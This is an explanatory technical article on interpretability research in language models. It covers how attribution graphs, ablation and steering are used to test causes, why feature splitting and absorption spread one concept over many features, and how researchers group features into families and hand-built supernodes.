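# Grouping many weak contributors in a neural network into coarse causal variables: supernodes and feature families

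## Features, attribution graphs and what it means to cause one output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those scores by the computation inside the network. They often find that one output depends on many internal components, few of which make much difference alone, so they commonly sort the components into groups and treat each group as a single cause.

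Whether it is sound to group many weak components into one causal variable depends on what they are, how researchers measure their effects, and what it means to cause one output on one prompt.

### From neurons to features

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position using many neurons. Both kinds add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. Later layers take this vector as input, and its final value determines the scores, or logits, of the candidate tokens.

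Neurons look like the natural parts to study, but a typical neuron is active on many unrelated topics. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to smear each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller piece of machinery, a dictionary, to rewrite the activations in more readable units. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form. The dictionary takes a vector of activations $h$ and computes

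$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$,

and then tries to reconstruct a target vector as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The function $f$ rules out negative values, and training rewards accurate reconstruction with only a few features active at a time. There are many features to choose from, often 32 times as many as the input has dimensions, or more. A feature thus comes with two directions: an encoder direction, which determines what switches it on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output when it is on. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

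When the target is the same vector as the input, the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it stands in for a step of computation and not just for a state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) introduced transcoders into circuit analysis because they let a researcher follow an effect across the MLP layer without passing through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, extended this approach with the cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

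Replacing all of a model's MLP neurons with transcoder features gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues built several for an 18-layer research model. The largest, with 10 million features, predicted the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, after they had removed the easy cases.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features are essentially single MLP neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that both line up with the same neuron. In late layers, these features account for around half of all feature activations. The other features are less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, about 9,800 of 32,000 features had a close match in the second run;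 at a million features, only about 22,000 did. The members of a feature group may therefore partly be a product of the training run.

### The attribution graph of one prompt

An attribution graph maps how one prompt led to one output. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt. They record which features are active and the gap at each layer between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. They add these gaps back as fixed quantities, called error nodes. They also freeze the remaining nonlinearities by holding the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators used to normalise activations at their values from this run. The resulting local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on this prompt, but may not do so on others.

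Freezing is what makes the arithmetic simple. With attention and normalisation held constant, everything that lies between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ then has the weight

$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$,

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from the source's decoder to the target's encoder. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature has edges of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 coming in, its input is 3, and it is active if 3 lies above its threshold. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs.

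Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why attention went where it did, which is sometimes the whole explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's answer of "B" on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph mostly led back to the letter B in the prompt and didn't show how the model had settled on 1945.

The method does better on a prompt that has become the standard illustration. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, feed features that promote the token "Austin". A shortcut also runs from Dallas to Austin directly. (Each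 of these steps is in fact a set of features, which the researchers merged by hand into what they call a supernode.)

Raw graphs are too big to read, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is to prune them. The algorithm first ignores the signs of the edges and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. It then calculates each node's influence by adding up the strengths of all paths from the node to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. By default, it keeps the most influential nodes until they cover about 80% of the total influence, then prunes the edges in a similar way. This removes about nine in ten nodes. The discarded nodes are individually weak but together carried roughly a fifth of the influence, a share that matters when studying weak contributors.

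Two scores describe how much of the computation a graph captures. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. Pruned nodes count as error in both scores. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55.

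### Ablation and steering

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature's activation inside the original model and measure the downstream effects. Ablation sets the activation to zero. Steering scales the activation, or shifts it by adding a quantity along the feature's decoder direction.

On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues pushed the Dallas features below zero, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

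Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero is often too weak to change the model's output in a meaningful way, so they often had to use negative multiples of the original value. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism, even where the graph is right about a feature's role. The number of features in a group also matters. In their acronym example, which the model completes with "DAG", only one feature promotes an A in second place. Multiplying its value by −1 hardly changed the output, and they needed a factor of −5 to see an effect. Other groups in the same graph had as many as six features acting together.

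Individual edges partly predict the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another feature and the measured effect of removing it. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) used the shifting kind of steering on graphs of whole conversations. They found that the sign of an edge almost always matched the sign of the effect, but the sizes matched less well as conversations grew longer. Some of this agreement is to be expected. If attention stays frozen during the experiment, the direct effect of one feature on the next will almost certainly match the graph, because both depend on the same fixed weights. The more informative test is whether the graph predicts effects two or more steps away.

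### Causal models and the but-for test

All of these experiments compare what happened with what would have happened. The standard formal tool for such comparisons is the causal model, associated above all with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. Everything downstream is then recomputed, and everything upstream stays as it was. Intervening therefore differs from observing. An observer can learn about the weather from a barometer reading, but forcing the needle to "fair" does not change the weather.

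The local replacement model is already a causal model in this sense. Its variables are activations and scores, and the equation for each feature adds up the incoming edges and applies the threshold. Ablation is an intervention that fixes a variable at zero. Unlike a historian or a coroner, a researcher studying a neural network can rerun the same event with one thing changed.

The simplest test of causation that uses such reruns is the but-for test from law, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened but for X. For example, a driver's speeding caused a crash if the crash would not have happened at a lawful speed. Applying the test to a feature means ablating the feature and checking whether the output changes.

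The question here is what caused one particular output. "Smoking causes lung cancer" states a general tendency, which can hold even if a particular smoker's cancer had some other origin, while "Smoking caused this patient's cancer" names an actual cause. Features for Texas may tend to promote "Austin" across thousands of prompts, but whether they produced "Austin" on this prompt is a question about actual causation. A feature that was inactive on this prompt did not promote anything. Attribution graphs describe single occasions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review of circuit research on the website Neuronpedia, call them "execution traces": a graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it does not directly give the method for adding any two numbers. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several formal definitions of an actual cause, most of them because the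 but-for test fails in cases like the following one.

### Seven features and one answer

Suppose exactly seven features have an edge into the score of "Austin" on the Dallas prompt, and each edge has a weight of 1, so the score is 7. The seven features do not affect each other. The only rival answer scores 3.5 regardless of these features, and the model gives the answer with the higher score. Real graphs are messier in every one of these respects.

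A causal model of this example needs seven variables $X_1, \dots, X_7$, each equal to 1 when its feature is active and 0 when the feature is ablated. Their sum is the score $S = X_1 + \dots + X_7$. The answer is "Austin" when $S$ exceeds 3.5 and the rival otherwise. The last column below gives a probability, computed from the two scores with a softmax, as is standard in language models.

| Features removed | Score of "Austin" | Answer | Probability of "Austin" |
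|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | Austin | 97% |
| any one | 6 | Austin | 92% |
| any three | 4 | Austin | 62% |
| any four | 3 | the rival | 38% |

If any one of the seven features had been missing, the model would still have answered "Austin", so by the but-for test none of them caused the answer. Yet together they supplied its whole score, and without all seven the rival answer would have won. The answer therefore has causes that the but-for test misses when it is applied to one feature at a time.

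One reasonable solution is to explain the score instead of the answer. Every feature then counts as a cause, because without it the score would have been 6. The edges of an attribution graph record roughly this kind of effect. But people usually want to know why a model gave a particular answer, refused, or wrote one word and not another, and those are all-or-nothing events that depend on some threshold.

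Stronger steering is a less satisfying solution. Multiplying one feature's activation by −3 lowers the score to 3, which flips the answer. With a factor of −1, flipping it takes two features, and with ablation it takes four. The number of features needed therefore depends partly on the strength of the intervention. A feature also could never reach −3 in an ordinary run, because activations do not go below zero. For these reasons, flipping the answer this way is poor evidence that it depended on that one feature.

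Ameisen and colleagues warn that necessity can be too restrictive a standard. The mechanisms they find often work in parallel, so a mechanism may be important to identify even if the model could have produced the same output without it.

One response is to group the seven features and remove them together. The score then falls to 0 and the answer flips, whereas removing any single feature doesn't flip it. But removing any four of the seven also flips the answer, as does removing all seven along with a feature that contributes nothing. This leaves three questions: whether the group is really a cause of the answer, why its boundary should be drawn in one place rather than another, and what information about the individual features grouping loses.

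## Why one concept is spread over many features

Each of the seven features in the running example supplies a seventh of the score of "Austin". A real graph could look like this for two reasons. The model may add up several separate, weak considerations, in which case the group summarizes seven different things. Or it may compute one strong quantity that the dictionary splits into seven features, in which case grouping them undoes the split. Both seem to happen, and it is often hard to tell which a given graph shows.

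### Splitting

Feature splitting is the best-documented way for a dictionary to end up with several features for one concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount an early example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small dictionary had one feature for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar pair of features in *A is for Absorption*, using a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on those that start with an uppercase "L".

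Splitting happens because training rewards a dictionary for keeping few features active at a time. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one per combination, needs only one. The second dictionary contains no additional information, but it scores better on sparsity.

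Clean splitting makes the same concept turn up as different features on different prompts, but it doesn't explain why seven features are active at once. The lowercase and uppercase features are never active on the same token, so a graph of one prompt would contain only one of them. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect of splitting across prompts by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but every candidate they found was active on only some. The features also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. Since the model was the same each time, that narrowing must come from the dictionary. Each narrow feature may still correspond to something real, such as a particular kind of sentence that calls for "during". But someone who looked at only one of the twelve graphs would see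 a "say 'during'" feature and couldn't tell how narrow it was.

### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive on some inputs that clearly contain its concept, because a more specific feature supplies the general feature's direction instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

Chanin and colleagues used artificial data, where the right answer is known, to show how this happens. They represented four concepts as perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each data point is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present in it. Concept 0 is present in 25% of data points, and concepts 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. They trained a sparse autoencoder with exactly four features on 100 million of these points, penalizing the features' total activation.

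When the four concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly, with one feature for each. Chanin and colleagues then made concept 1 occur only where concept 0 was also present, still in 5% of data points, just as the word "short" always comes with the property of starting with S. The features for concepts 2 and 3 were the same as before. Feature 0 still added the direction of concept 0, but now only when concept 0 was present without concept 1. Feature 1 added the directions of both concepts 0 and 1 whenever concept 1 was present.

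A count of active features shows what the autoencoder gains by this:

| Data point contains | Share of data points | Active features, one per concept | Active features, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither concept 0 nor 1 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| concept 0 only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| both | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, but absorption does so with fewer active features. This experiment penalizes the size of the activations rather than their number, but absorption still lowers the penalty. If each feature's direction has length 1, the penalty for a point with both concepts is 1 + 1 = 2 without absorption and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with it. If the concepts were independent, absorption would make the reconstruction worse, because three quarters of the points with concept 1 would lack concept 0, and feature 1 would still add concept 0's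 direction to them.

The same thing happens in real models. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that picks out tokens starting with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But it is inactive on the token "short", which the model can spell, and a feature for the word "short" is active instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's is, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it adds roughly the same amount of that direction. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" feature changed the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of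 public ones.

Absorption is a problem when grouping features by label. A researcher who collected every feature labelled "starts with S" would miss the "short" feature, which is the one that matters on the token "short".

### Many parts in the model itself

Splitting and absorption are products of dictionary training, but some models may themselves use many weak parts. In the joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues describe how models find a word that rhymes with "bent". Some features promote the whole "-ent" rhyme. Others promote words that end in "-nt", "-en" or "-es", which match the rhyme only loosely. The reviewers could not tell whether the model adds up rough rules, which the review calls a "consensus of heuristics", or the transcoder split a single rhyme feature.

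The graph can't settle this, because its nodes are the transcoder's features either way. Finding the same partial rules in transcoders of other sizes, and in ones trained from other random starting points, would be evidence for real heuristics. But the rules may not recur, since Shabalin and Piotrowski could match so few features between training runs.

The review also covers work by the company Goodfire on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. One feature suppresses numbers below 11 and promotes larger ones, but only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. Others promote large numbers regardless of the starting year. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this prompt. The reviewers think some of these features are probably narrow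 because of training for sparsity.

For addition, there is a firmer argument that the model needs several units. Ameisen and colleagues consider a feature whose input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. So if the feature is above its threshold for the first two sums, it must be above it for at least one of the other two. No single feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, since it would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The graph for 36 + 59 instead contains intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. The constraint also applies to the model's own neurons, because they too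 apply a nonlinearity to a sum of inputs.

Models also repeat similar work across layers. In many models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, so information written by an early layer becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. When a separate transcoder is trained on each layer, many layers have a feature for the same job, and all of these features appear in the graph. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the repeated work with one feature, so the number of contributors a researcher sees depends on the dictionary, even though the repetition is in the model.

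### Curves cut into pieces

Each feature adds a single direction, but models seem to represent some things along curves. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers on something like a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. As a number grows, its point moves along the helix's axis while circling it. If the helix has a period of ten, all numbers that end in 6 are at the same angle around the axis, and adding 3 always turns the point by the same amount.

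Attribution graphs of addition contain lookup-table features and no helix. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, not shape. The lookup-table features may therefore be how the transcoder represents a smoother operation. The argument about thresholds still holds, but it shows only that the model needs intermediate steps, which need not be lookup tables.

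Shattering produces many weak contributors, as points on a circle of radius 1 illustrate. Suppose a feature is active when a point's component along the feature's direction exceeds 0.8. Each feature is then active within about 37 degrees of its direction, so five evenly spaced features are enough to cover the circle. With twenty, about four features are active at every point. Each active feature carries part of the information about the point's position, but may not individually correspond to anything in the model.

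The days of the week seem to be a real example of one concept spread over many features. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a cluster of GPT-2 features reconstructs the names of the days as a cycle. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites the same work for clusters of features that represent inherently multi-dimensional structures. Grouping such features is clearly right, though describing the group takes more than one number.

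### Families in a finished dictionary

If a dictionary has spread a concept over many features, their activation patterns may show which ones belong together. O'Neill and colleagues used this idea to define feature families, each consisting of a broad parent feature and several narrower children from the same dictionary. They trained their dictionaries on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, with one vector for each abstract. Features therefore count as active together when they are active on the same abstract, which is a much looser condition than being active on the same token.

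The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep only the features with reliable labels. A language model that sees a feature's label must be able to predict on which unseen abstracts the feature is active, with an F1 score and a correlation of at least 0.8.
2. For each pair of features $i$ and $j$, count the abstracts on which both are active and divide by the number on which $i$ is active. If a child is active on 100 abstracts and its parent is active on 95 of those, the result is 0.95. Discard links below 0.1.
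3. Prune the remaining links to a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the features without forming loops.
4. Point each link from the feature that is active more often to the one that is active less often.
5. Start from each feature with no incoming link and follow the links downwards. The features reached in this way form a family.
6. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all, to find smaller and overlapping families. Then drop near-duplicates, which are families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

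To measure the families' quality, O'Neill and colleagues had a language model write one description of each family and then use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. They also measured how often parents and children are active together, and compared this with how often the children are active with each other.

| Abstracts | Features in dictionary | Family size | Correlation of predictions with activity | Parent–child co-activation, relative to child–child | Features in a well-described family |
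|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| astronomy | 3,072 | 6 | 0.76 | 11.0 | 36% |
| astronomy | 6,144 | 6 | 0.73 | 11.8 | 31% |
| astronomy | 9,216 | 7 | 0.70 | 6.9 | 24% |
| machine learning | 3,072 | 5 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 23% |
| machine learning | 6,144 | 5 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 30% |
| machine learning | 9,216 | 7 | 0.71 | 1.2 | 41% |

The astronomy families largely fit the defined hierarchy, because children are often active with their parent and rarely with one another. In the largest machine-learning dictionary, the ratio of these two frequencies is close to 1, so "parent" and "child" mean little there. The family descriptions predict activity less well than the labels of the individual features, all of which had to reach a correlation of 0.8 to qualify. Most features don't belong to any well-described family.

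O'Neill and colleagues then changed the activations of whole families inside a search engine for papers, to see whether the results shifted towards or away from the family's topic. This was about as accurate as changing single features. It beat having a language model rewrite the query, but only when they turned a family down. They suggest that turning a concept down requires changing all the features related to it, while turning it up doesn't require every narrow child feature to be active. If they are right, a family may be a good unit for ablation but a poor one for steering upwards.

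A family of this kind also differs from the seven features behind "Austin". In a clean hierarchy, a single input activates only the parent and perhaps one child. Seven features that are all active on the same prompt and push in the same direction would need another explanation, such as overlapping pieces of a curve or separate heuristics.

Co-activation can also link unrelated features. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, examined the common rule that a child should be active only when its parent is, which relies on the same ratio as step 2 above. They found a feature with no discernible meaning that was active on 20% of all tokens, and by this rule it was a perfect parent to most of the narrower features they could interpret. Another feature was active mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". The rule gave it two sensible children and one that was active on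 "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was also faintly active on those words. The first step of O'Neill and colleagues' algorithm would remove many meaningless features, but the algorithm offers less protection against faint activations, because step 2 counts weak and strong activations equally.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a simple classifier to find the direction in the model's activations that best marks the child's concept, and require both the child's and the parent's decoder directions to line up with it. The political feature fails this test because the time feature's direction has little to do with politics.

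### Dictionaries with coarse levels built in

Another approach, which Ameisen and colleagues argue for, is to change the training so that the dictionary keeps its general features. They call current dictionaries a "flat" instrument and want one in which broad and narrow features can coexist.

The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size at the same time (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 features must reconstruct the input by themselves, and so must the first 4,000 and the full 16,000. The training loss adds up the errors of all three reconstructions. This encourages the early features to be general and the later ones to be specific (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025).

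It also penalizes absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 1,000 features and the "short" feature comes later. If the "starts with S" feature is inactive on the word "short", the smallest dictionary can't reconstruct the "starts with S" direction, so its error increases.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on the benchmark suite SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B substantially reduced splitting, absorption and the merging of independent concepts into one feature. Their reconstruction was still competitive. Training them takes more computation, because each nested dictionary needs its own reconstruction. The method also does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

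The broad concept also does not necessarily come first. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses the extreme case in which the smallest dictionary has a single feature. In its model of the data, the average input is a mixture of the parent's direction and the extra direction of every child, so the best single feature may be a blend of them all. Proving that this feature matches the parent requires an additional assumption, such as one about how the data are centred.

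Matryoshka training orders features from general to specific, but it doesn't record which child belongs to which parent. Tree SAE assigns a parent to each feature below the top level, and the feature can be active only when its parent is. The loss trains each level, together with those above it, to reconstruct the input, which pushes the directions of parent and child to align. From time to time during training, the method moves children that are never active to parents with more unexplained error.

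Cao and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 small, mostly with 24,000 features, of which 32 to 80 were active per token. Tree SAE and Matryoshka both did much better on splitting and absorption than an ordinary autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Tree SAE was slightly worse than Matryoshka at keeping independent concepts apart, but reconstructed the activations better than both other designs. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time. Tree SAE also contained far more parent–child pairs that met both of the conditions above, although its training was designed to produce such pairs. However, it had many dead features, which are never active and so waste capacity. At 49,000 features, its lead over Matryoshka on splitting and absorption had largely disappeared.

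### No canonical set of units

All these methods would be easier to judge if there were a correct set of features to compare them with. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical and require it to be unique, complete, and made of atomic units, meaning units that don't break down into smaller ones. Their experiments suggest that sparse autoencoders don't provide such a set.

To test whether smaller dictionaries are complete, they added features to them from larger ones, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 features. If adding a feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, the feature carries information that the dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the dictionary already covered that information, which is now represented twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they approximated the test by counting a feature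 as new if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every feature in the smaller dictionary. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure" and has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

One test of whether features are atomic is to train a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" approximated each of 49,152 directions by combining about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces that included science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. The Android feature split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with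 20% by chance. The basic directions also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. These results are good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are combinations, but the account is incomplete because the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

Larger dictionaries thus add information that smaller ones miss and reorganize information that smaller ones already capture. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, so a canonical set of features may still exist outside the range they tested.

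Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that splitting features further will produce clean units. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and ask when a combination of features will all be active on those inputs and no others. A finite number of standard features can do this only if no other input lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. Nested concepts can violate this condition. For example, if the inputs about dogs lie in the middle of the inputs about animals, no such combination picks out "animals other than dogs", however many features the dictionary has. The result doesn't apply directly to groups whose members have additive effects and need not all be active, but it does show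 that a bigger dictionary can't guarantee an exact combination for every concept.

Training a small dictionary, whose features are broad to begin with, might avoid much of the trouble, but it loses a good deal of information. In Leask and colleagues' series, the reconstruction error falls from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, while the number of active features per token rises only from 35 to 44. Ameisen and colleagues preferred to keep the large dictionary and merge related features into supernodes by hand, although this is laborious and probably loses some information too.

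## How researchers group features by hand

Grouping by hand starts from a pruned attribution graph, which often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues explore the graph in an interactive viewer, which shows the text examples that activate each feature most, the feature's effects on the output, and the nodes it connects to. They label the nodes that seem to matter, merge those that seem to play the same role on the prompt being studied, and draw a diagram with one box per group.

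### Labelling and merging

Features near the network's input and output are the easiest to label. Early features tend to respond to one word or a few closely related words, and late features tend to promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so labelling them takes more evidence, including which other features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

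The researchers demonstrate merging features on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to that word in different capitalizations and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode.

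Ameisen and colleagues call a shared property of this kind a facet. A feature can have several facets, and the prompt determines which one matters. For instance, one of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas prompt responds to law and government in Texas. The law facet has little to do with naming the state's capital, but it could matter most in a question about Texan courts. A supernode therefore groups features for one prompt, whereas O'Neill and colleagues' feature families hold for a whole dictionary.

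Each node is a feature at a particular token position, so one feature can appear in a graph several times. Lindsey and colleagues find that these repeats usually have similar edges, which makes merging them fairly safe, but researchers don't always do so. Hanna and colleagues' public tool stores each group's members in the graph's web address, so anyone can look them up. In their Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, the "Texas" group has six features from layers 4 to 20, all at the token "Dallas". One of the six is also active at the next token, "is", but they left that node out of the group. In their graph for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, the "basketball" group includes the same feature twice, at "Jordan" and at the last word. They say only that they group nodes that appear to perform similar functions, which doesn't settle whether to group repeats of a feature.

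### Grounds for putting features together

Ameisen and colleagues may merge nodes when the features activate in similar contexts, have similar embedding or output effects, or have similar incoming or outgoing edges. They choose among these criteria based on the claim they want to make about the mechanism.

Researchers also generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

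Researchers also prefer to group features that affect later nodes in the same direction. If one member raises a later node and another lowers it, scaling both by the same factor may cancel their effects, and the group would seem to have no effect even though both members matter.

The first wish fits groups that repeat one signal across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which is a natural unit. But edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so two features in the same layer can't promote each other, however alike they are. The seven features behind "Austin" in the running example don't affect each other. They meet the second wish but not the first, so someone who treated both as strict rules could not group them.

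Similar labels are a weak reason to group features. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two features were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second left the answer unchanged. The second feature mostly connects to later features for hex codes, the numerical codes for colours in programming. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

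The researchers then collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features. In each set, only one feature changed the model's answer when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 means that the right feature always came first and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 when it saw each feature's top examples and output effects, and 0.355 when it also saw the later features that each one typically influences. Standard labels were thus barely better than guessing, although the sets were designed to be hard.

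That is a reason to give edges more weight than labels. A feature with no effect of its own may still belong in the group, since none of the seven features behind "Austin" changes the answer alone.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder directions or by the graph's edges, but at the time no automated method covered the range of groups they needed.

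### Edges between groups

The finished diagram also needs edges between its boxes. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues compute

$E_{S \to T} = \dfrac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{s \to t}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$,

where $A'_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the edge between two individual nodes and $f_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds up the contributions of the source's members and then takes a weighted average over the target's members.

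Suppose the target group has two members. The first gets all its input from outside the group, so $f = 1$. The second gets three quarters of its input from the first, so $f = 0.25$. If the source group's edges add up to 0.6 for the first member and 0.1 for the second, the edge between the groups is

$(1 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.5$.

A plain average would be 0.35. When members of a group promote each other, the later ones take most of their input from the earlier ones, and the weighting keeps this from making the group look weakly driven.

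Researchers add the weights of the edges from a source group's members rather than averaging them, so many weak contributors can make one strong edge. In the running example, the seven equal edges into the score of "Austin" become one edge seven times as strong.

### Steering a whole group

To test a group, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the activation of every member by the same factor, typically −1, inside the original model, so activations of 4 and 0.5 become −4 and −0.5. Steering the seven features behind "Austin" this way would lower the score from 7 to −7, twice the change that ablation produces.

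The features of a cross-layer transcoder complicate this, because each one writes to many layers and the members of a group often start in different layers. The researchers therefore choose a range of layers and proceed as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations, MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. At each layer in the range, work out what the MLP output would be if the group's members had their new activations.
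3. Run the model on from the last layer of the range, using these altered outputs and the original attention patterns.
4. Measure the total activation of every other group as a fraction of its original value, along with the change in the output probabilities.

Constrained patching fixes the altered outputs across a range of layers in advance, so that the same effect isn't counted twice. If an intervention simply added to the residual stream at every layer, a change at layer 2 might already alter what layer 3 computes, and the intervention would then alter layer 3 again. But fixing the outputs also means that nothing inside the range can react to the change.

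The measured effect therefore depends on the range. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features work mostly through groups in layer 13 and later that promote parts of "DAG". Those groups can respond to the loss of "Analytics" if the range stops before layer 13. Extending the range over them holds them at their original activations, which shrinks the measured effect. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues report the range that suppresses the output most, which favours large effects.

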